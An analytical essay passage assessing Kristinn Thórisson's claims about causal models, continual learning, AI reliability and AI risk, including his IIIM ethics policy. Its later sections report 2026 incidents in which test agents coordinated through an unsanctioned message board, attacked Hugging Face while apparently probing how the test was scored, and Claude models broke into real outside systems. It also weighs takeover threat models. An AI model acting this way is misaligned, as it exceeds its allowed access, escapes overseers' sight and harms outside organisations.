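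### Do capable agents have causal models?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The theorem holds for any such agent, however it works or learns, so it covers neural networks as well as AERA.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent always sees which one it is in. If the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and these probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times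 that of the best possible agent.

The proof extracts the model by giving the agent choices. Suppose that pressing a lever sometimes opens a hatch. A robot can succeed either by pressing the lever 100 times and having the hatch open more than 30 times, or by pressing it 100 times and having it open 30 times or fewer. A competent robot will go for the likelier of the two, and its choice shows whether it treats the hatch as opening on more or less than about 30% of presses. Changing the number 30 and asking again narrows the estimate. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

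|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 when n is 11, 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.02 when n is 1,001. An agent that succeeds at longer tasks must therefore have a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action does not need a model.

Under these assumptions, the theorem shows that Thórisson is right about something he has long said, that a general intelligence needs models of the effects of interventions. P(s′ | s, a) is such a model because it gives the probability of each state that could follow an action. But a network that became general enough would have one too, even if its developers had trained it only to choose good actions. This rules out the argument that deep learning cannot contain causal models because it deals in statistics. The theorem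 also limits the reply that performance is not understanding, because good enough performance on enough goals guarantees that the agent has such a model.

He can still object, because a high benchmark score does not prove that an LLM meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem also assumes that the environment's probabilities never change, which rules out surprises like the swapped controls in the pole-balancing study. Its bound is weak for rare events. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound for n = 101 and δ = 0.1 allows an error of almost 0.005, nearly five times the true probability. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes it as normal for a model to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose, but an agent in the real world cannot always tell beforehand which properties those are.

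The agent also sees everything relevant, so there can be no hidden cause like air pressure. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond fully observed environments and shows that goals built from only two different subgoals are enough. Even so, the model exists in the sense that an outsider can calculate it from the agent's choices. The agent itself may be unable to inspect the model, correct one part of it or use it to explain anything, all of which Thórisson's explanation hypothesis requires.

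Experiments on LLMs test whether they can discover a causal structure by acting and then use it elsewhere. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) notes that people do this after minimal exposure, that classical reinforcement learners fail at it catastrophically, and that the ability of LLMs had not been characterised. The paper's subtitle, "How AI Differs from Humans in Causal Transfer", suggests that a gap remains. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) evaluated LLM agents in a synthetic environment and reports that additional structure around the model enabled them to reorganise the set of hypotheses they consider. If designers have to add that structure, Thórisson has a point about what the model lacks on its own, though a deep-learning system would still be doing the reasoning.

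### Learning that lasts

The results of 2026 provide little evidence about whether AI systems meet the criterion of cumulative learning. A model can solve an ARC-AGI-3 environment and retain nothing from it, and writing a proof of VP ≠ VNP does not by itself make a model better at mathematics.

Repeating the pole-balancing design with an LLM would not settle the question either. A model with frozen weights would easily pass the return to phase A because it would not have forgotten anything. A fairer test would have an agent work through hundreds of related tasks over several months, without help from its developers, and measure whether lessons from the early tasks helped with the later ones. Some of the tasks would need to teach conflicting lessons.

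Current systems do not meet this criterion in normal use, and success on separate tasks does not change that. Thórisson can therefore make this criticism without arguing that performance is not understanding. Developers currently freeze their models, but this is not evidence that a deep network could never learn continually.

### Reliability

Thórisson also says that deep networks cannot detect when they are making things up, and so cannot be fully trusted. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026), supports his conclusion about trust. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from questions that some model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the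 average fell to 86%.

Random mistakes alone could produce a drop of that size. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will get five answers in a row right only 0.97⁵ = 86% of the time. People make careless mistakes too. But if a model fails because the wording has changed slightly, that is a sign of the shallow knowledge Thórisson suspects, and the overall figure does not separate such failures from random ones. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so most of the failures came from misreading pictures, which has little to do with confusing correlations and causes.

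The exam did not test whether the models could identify their own errors. A model could score 86% and flag every error, or score 98% and express equal confidence in all its answers. Asking a model the same question several times can expose some errors, because at least one answer must be wrong if they disagree, but it cannot expose a mistake the model makes every time. To test Thórisson's claim, researchers would have to compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, especially in situations unlike those it was trained on, where he expects the two not to match.

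## What does he conclude about risk, and has his view changed since 2022?

Thórisson does not expect current AI to take over the world, but he would not trust it with his life, and he thinks governments and companies are likely to misuse it. The danger that a machine might pursue aims that conflict with what people want is separate from the danger that people might use an obedient machine to harm others. For more than a decade he has treated a takeover by machines as remote and directed his warnings at the people who control them.

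### Before ChatGPT

In August 2012, Thórisson answered questions about AI risk from the blogger Alexander Kruel. IIIM wrote in *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI* that the interview had helped dispel some concerns and misconceptions.

According to IIIM, he said on the Icelandic radio news programme Spegillinn that a machine would need general intelligence to threaten society, and that researchers were at least two decades from building one. He thought science knew too little about how general intelligence works, in brains or in computers, to build a machine that could learn to hold a tool as a child does. IIIM's summary is undated, but his Reykjavik University page lists two Spegillinn interviews, on August 11, 2015 and October 4, 2017. The summary fits the 2015 interview better, since that one covered the effects of automation on society. If that is the right interview,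 his forecast would rule out AGI before about 2035.

The same list describes another interview that August as covering the "scare tactics" of "AI fearmongers", among them Bill Gates, Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. That autumn he told Iceland Review (2015) that robots destroying humanity was still too hypothetical to be more than science fiction. He compared AI to Henry Ford's conveyor belt, a tool people can use or abuse, and thought it more realistic that machines would take people's jobs. But he also said that a takeover would require truly self-programming systems, and that his own university had some interesting early work on them.

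In Reykjavík Grapevine's *The Rise Of The Machines* (2016), Thórisson said he would not entrust his life to an AI "right now". He gave the example of a self-driving car that comes to a stop sign full of bullet holes. Nobody can predict what the car will do, because its designers cannot think of every variation beforehand. A machine that could judge how reliable its knowledge is would notice that it was unsure and choose the safest manoeuvre. He said designers could let such a machine keep learning after release, and it would become "safer and safer over time".

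He suggested that people fear intelligent machines because the human mind quickly sorts anything surprising into friend or foe. That may explain the fear, but it doesn't show whether the fear is justified.

### The ethics policy

IIIM adopted an ethics policy at the end of August 2015. Robohub's *Icelandic research institute unveils ethical robotics policy* (2015) called IIIM the first research centre in the world to renounce the development of robotic technology for military use. IIIM (2015) wrote in its newsletter that creating intelligent machines is not unethical and that "what matters is how they are used". IIIM's *Ethics Policy* warned of rising military spending, including on automated weapons, and of governments that use advanced technology to spy on law-abiding citizens.

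The current version, IIIM's *A Civilian A.I. Policy*, dates from April 6, 2025. The institute refuses military funding and any project intended to injure people, invade their privacy, violate their human rights, break the law or prepare for war. It will not work with organisations that armed forces fund or control, or with civilian institutions that had military funding for 15% or more of their projects over the past five years.

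The two threats are the same in both versions. In 2015, IIIM illustrated the spread of AI with Siri, Google's search engine and IBM's Watson, and asked whether only "a few individuals, groups, and governments" would benefit. The 2025 version uses ChatGPT, AlphaFold and humanoid robots as examples instead, and adds companies to those who might keep the benefits for themselves.

The policy bans projects *intended* to do harm, so it covers misuse far better than accidents. It would allow a project to build a household robot even if nobody knew how the robot would behave after a year of learning.

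### Statements since 2022

The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle devoted an episode of its series *Techtopia* to AGI and to Thórisson's path from a 12-year-old interested in robots to a researcher. IIIM's announcement of the episode is undated, but it comes below an item about a March 2023 article in a news feed that appears to run from newest to oldest, so the episode was probably slightly earlier. The presenter, Janosch Delcker, rather than Thórisson, mentioned warnings that AGI could threaten human existence.

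According to IIIM, Thórisson said in a University World News article on March 4, 2023, that technologies like ChatGPT were rather far from real intelligence, though good practice for what might come. He predicted that over the next three decades new methods would replace those based on neural networks and make automation more trustworthy.

That year he also co-wrote a paper with Amelie Vallentin and Hugo Latapie on the unsustainability of deep neural networks. This objection differs from his theoretical ones, because a method could require too many resources to be worth using and still produce general intelligence.

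In March 2024, the German edition of MIT Technology Review asked him how to recognise AGI. He said, as quoted in IIIM's *Are Super-Intelligent Machines Coming?*, that a valid test would measure whether a system can learn autonomously, innovate, pursue new objectives, and explain, predict, create and simulate phenomena. These criteria are close to his 2016 tests of understanding, with autonomy and novelty added. He also said that real understanding comes from interaction and experiment. He did not think general or superintelligent machines were "just around the corner", because too many basic questions about intelligence were still open, but he hoped they would eventually help with disease, poverty and climate change. IIIM adds that AERA already has the abilities his test would measure, a claim that goes well beyond what AERA's small published demonstrations support.

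His longest statement on the dangers is an essay, *Laughable Madness*. It responds to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which recommended on November 19, 2024 that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Thórisson argued that the original Manhattan Project rested on well-tested physics, while nothing similar exists for intelligence. He compared the proposal to a giant programme of alchemy in the 1100s, when people tried to make gold without a theory of matter. He thought training on text would not help because text is only a by-product of intelligence, and he likened the idea to making a fryer from a fried egg.

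A lack of theory is a better reason to distrust forecasts, including confident forecasts of failure, than to expect failure. The alchemists failed without a theory, but engineers built working steam engines more than a century before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics, and evolution produced human intelligence with no theory at all.

Thórisson's warning about the consequences is more original. He called the plan a recipe for a "deeply nefarious future". He expected it to produce unreliable technology that its backers would present as AGI. He also expected other countries to join the race, and armies to accept weapons that sometimes killed the wrong people, since "destruction feeds on chaos". Multinational companies would become still more powerful.

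He was also dismissive of generative AI as a product, saying it still felt like a solution in search of a problem. Helgason, a former doctoral student of his, had taken a milder view in *A Grounded Assessment of the Generative A.I. Explosion*, on IIIM's own website. He stressed that LLMs only approximate the functions they learn and so cannot guarantee correct answers, but thought they could already create significant business value.

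*Laughable Madness*, which has an addition dated January 11, 2025, appears to be Thórisson's latest dated essay on the subject. Others share his view that the industry has neglected something important. IceNews' *World's leading Artificial General Intelligence conference to be held in Reykjavík* (2025) quotes Matthew Ikle, the chair of the August 2025 conference, as expecting AGI to need "paradigm shifts" and not "small tweaks". The Turing Award winner Richard Sutton planned to use his keynote there to call for systems that learn continually.

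### Has he revised his forecasts?

Thórisson's view of the technology has hardly changed since 2022. He still holds that neural networks do not learn in the ordinary sense, that nobody can trust them to change after release, and that general intelligence requires better theory. His concern about military use goes back to 2015. Since 2022, he has published the paper on unsustainability and warned more strongly about corporate power.

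He has also come to emphasise that a race to AGI could be disastrous even if nobody reaches it. In a radio interview on Spegillinn, he had said that a machine needs general intelligence to threaten society, but in *Laughable Madness* he attributes the threat to technology he considers "sub-par". The two statements are compatible if he meant in the interview that a machine needs general intelligence to become a threat by itself.

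None of his later statements clearly revises the forecast of at least two decades. In 2023 he predicted that neural networks would be replaced over 30 years, which is a different event, and in 2024 he gave no year. Neural networks have become more dominant since 2023, but most of the 30 years remain.

Whether the older forecast has already failed depends on how AGI is defined. In September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI and the new GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there". The AGI Society, which Thórisson co-founded, responded with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed. It notes that neither man defined AGI and that no test is generally accepted. If Huang and Brockman are using the right standard, AGI arrived about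 nine years before Thórisson thought possible. By his own standard it has not arrived, because a model that learns nothing lasting from its work does not qualify.

### Does a dangerous machine have to be general?

Thórisson's reassurance on Spegillinn depends on the claims that only a generally intelligent machine can threaten society and that no such machine will exist for decades. If both are true, no machine will threaten humanity's survival for decades.

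There is a good case for the claim that a takeover requires generality. People would resist, and they would do things the machine had never encountered. A system that broke down whenever its circumstances changed would soon lose. Unreliability offers some protection too. If a plan has 50 steps, each step works 95% of the time, and a single failure ruins everything, the chance of success is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

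But this protection shrinks if the machine can notice a failed step and try again. It also disappears when one success is enough. An attack that works only 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 300 independent attempts with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Software can easily make 300 attempts, so a system that is far too unreliable to drive a car may still be dangerous to a computer network.

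A more serious difficulty is that "general" has to mean the same thing in both claims. A takeover might require broad competence, such as skill at hacking, persuasion and planning. Thórisson uses a much stricter standard when he denies that current systems are general, and a system could have that competence without meeting his standard. If its developers froze its weights and released a better version every few months, the lack of learning between releases would give people little reason to feel safer.

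Something can cause harm on a large scale without understanding anything. Viruses have killed millions of people without having any model of the people they infect. The comparison has limits, since viruses evolve and copy themselves without help, while people can normally switch off a computer. But it does show that a lack of real understanding does not prove that something is harmless.

### The break-ins of 2026

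Two sets of incidents in 2026 bear on this argument. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

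In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four other cases, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

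Thórisson could reasonably treat Anthropic's cases as similar to the damaged stop sign example. The models met a situation that did not match what they had been told, and did not respond with the caution he wants from a machine that can assess its own knowledge. Human error also played a large part, and people had assigned the models hacking tasks. None of the incidents came close to threatening society, so they do not refute what he said on Spegillinn.

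These incidents do make his reassurance less useful. By his standard the systems lacked general intelligence, yet they attacked real organisations without anyone intending it. They fit poorly into his picture of AI as a conveyor belt, because they looked for ways round the test they had been set. They did not need lasting aims of their own, only an assigned task, enough skill and too little restraint. IIIM's ban on intentionally harmful projects would not necessarily have prevented any of this.

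### Would a machine that understands be safer?

Thórisson wants to make AI more reliable by building machines that understand what they are doing, which would probably prevent many accidents. A car that could detect when it could not read a sign would be safer than one that guessed, and a model that gave enough weight to evidence about its surroundings might have stopped before breaking into a real company.

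The Hugging Face case is harder for him. If the agents were trying to find out how the test was scored, a better understanding of computer networks would have helped them. Knowing what an action will cause makes an agent better at achieving its goals, whether or not its designers intended those goals.

Thórisson said in 2015 that a robot takeover would require self-programming systems, which he is trying to build. The abstract of *Bounded Seed-AGI* (2014), on his publications page, calls for machines that can "re-assess and re-define the fulfillment" of their mission when circumstances change. It describes AERA as improving itself "within the boundaries imposed by its designers". Those boundaries matter much more for a machine that can reinterpret its mission than for one that follows a fixed routine. A system that can inspect its own knowledge may also be easier for people to inspect, which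 is an advantage of his approach over opaque networks. But inspection helps only if people can recognise a dangerous goal and can still correct it.
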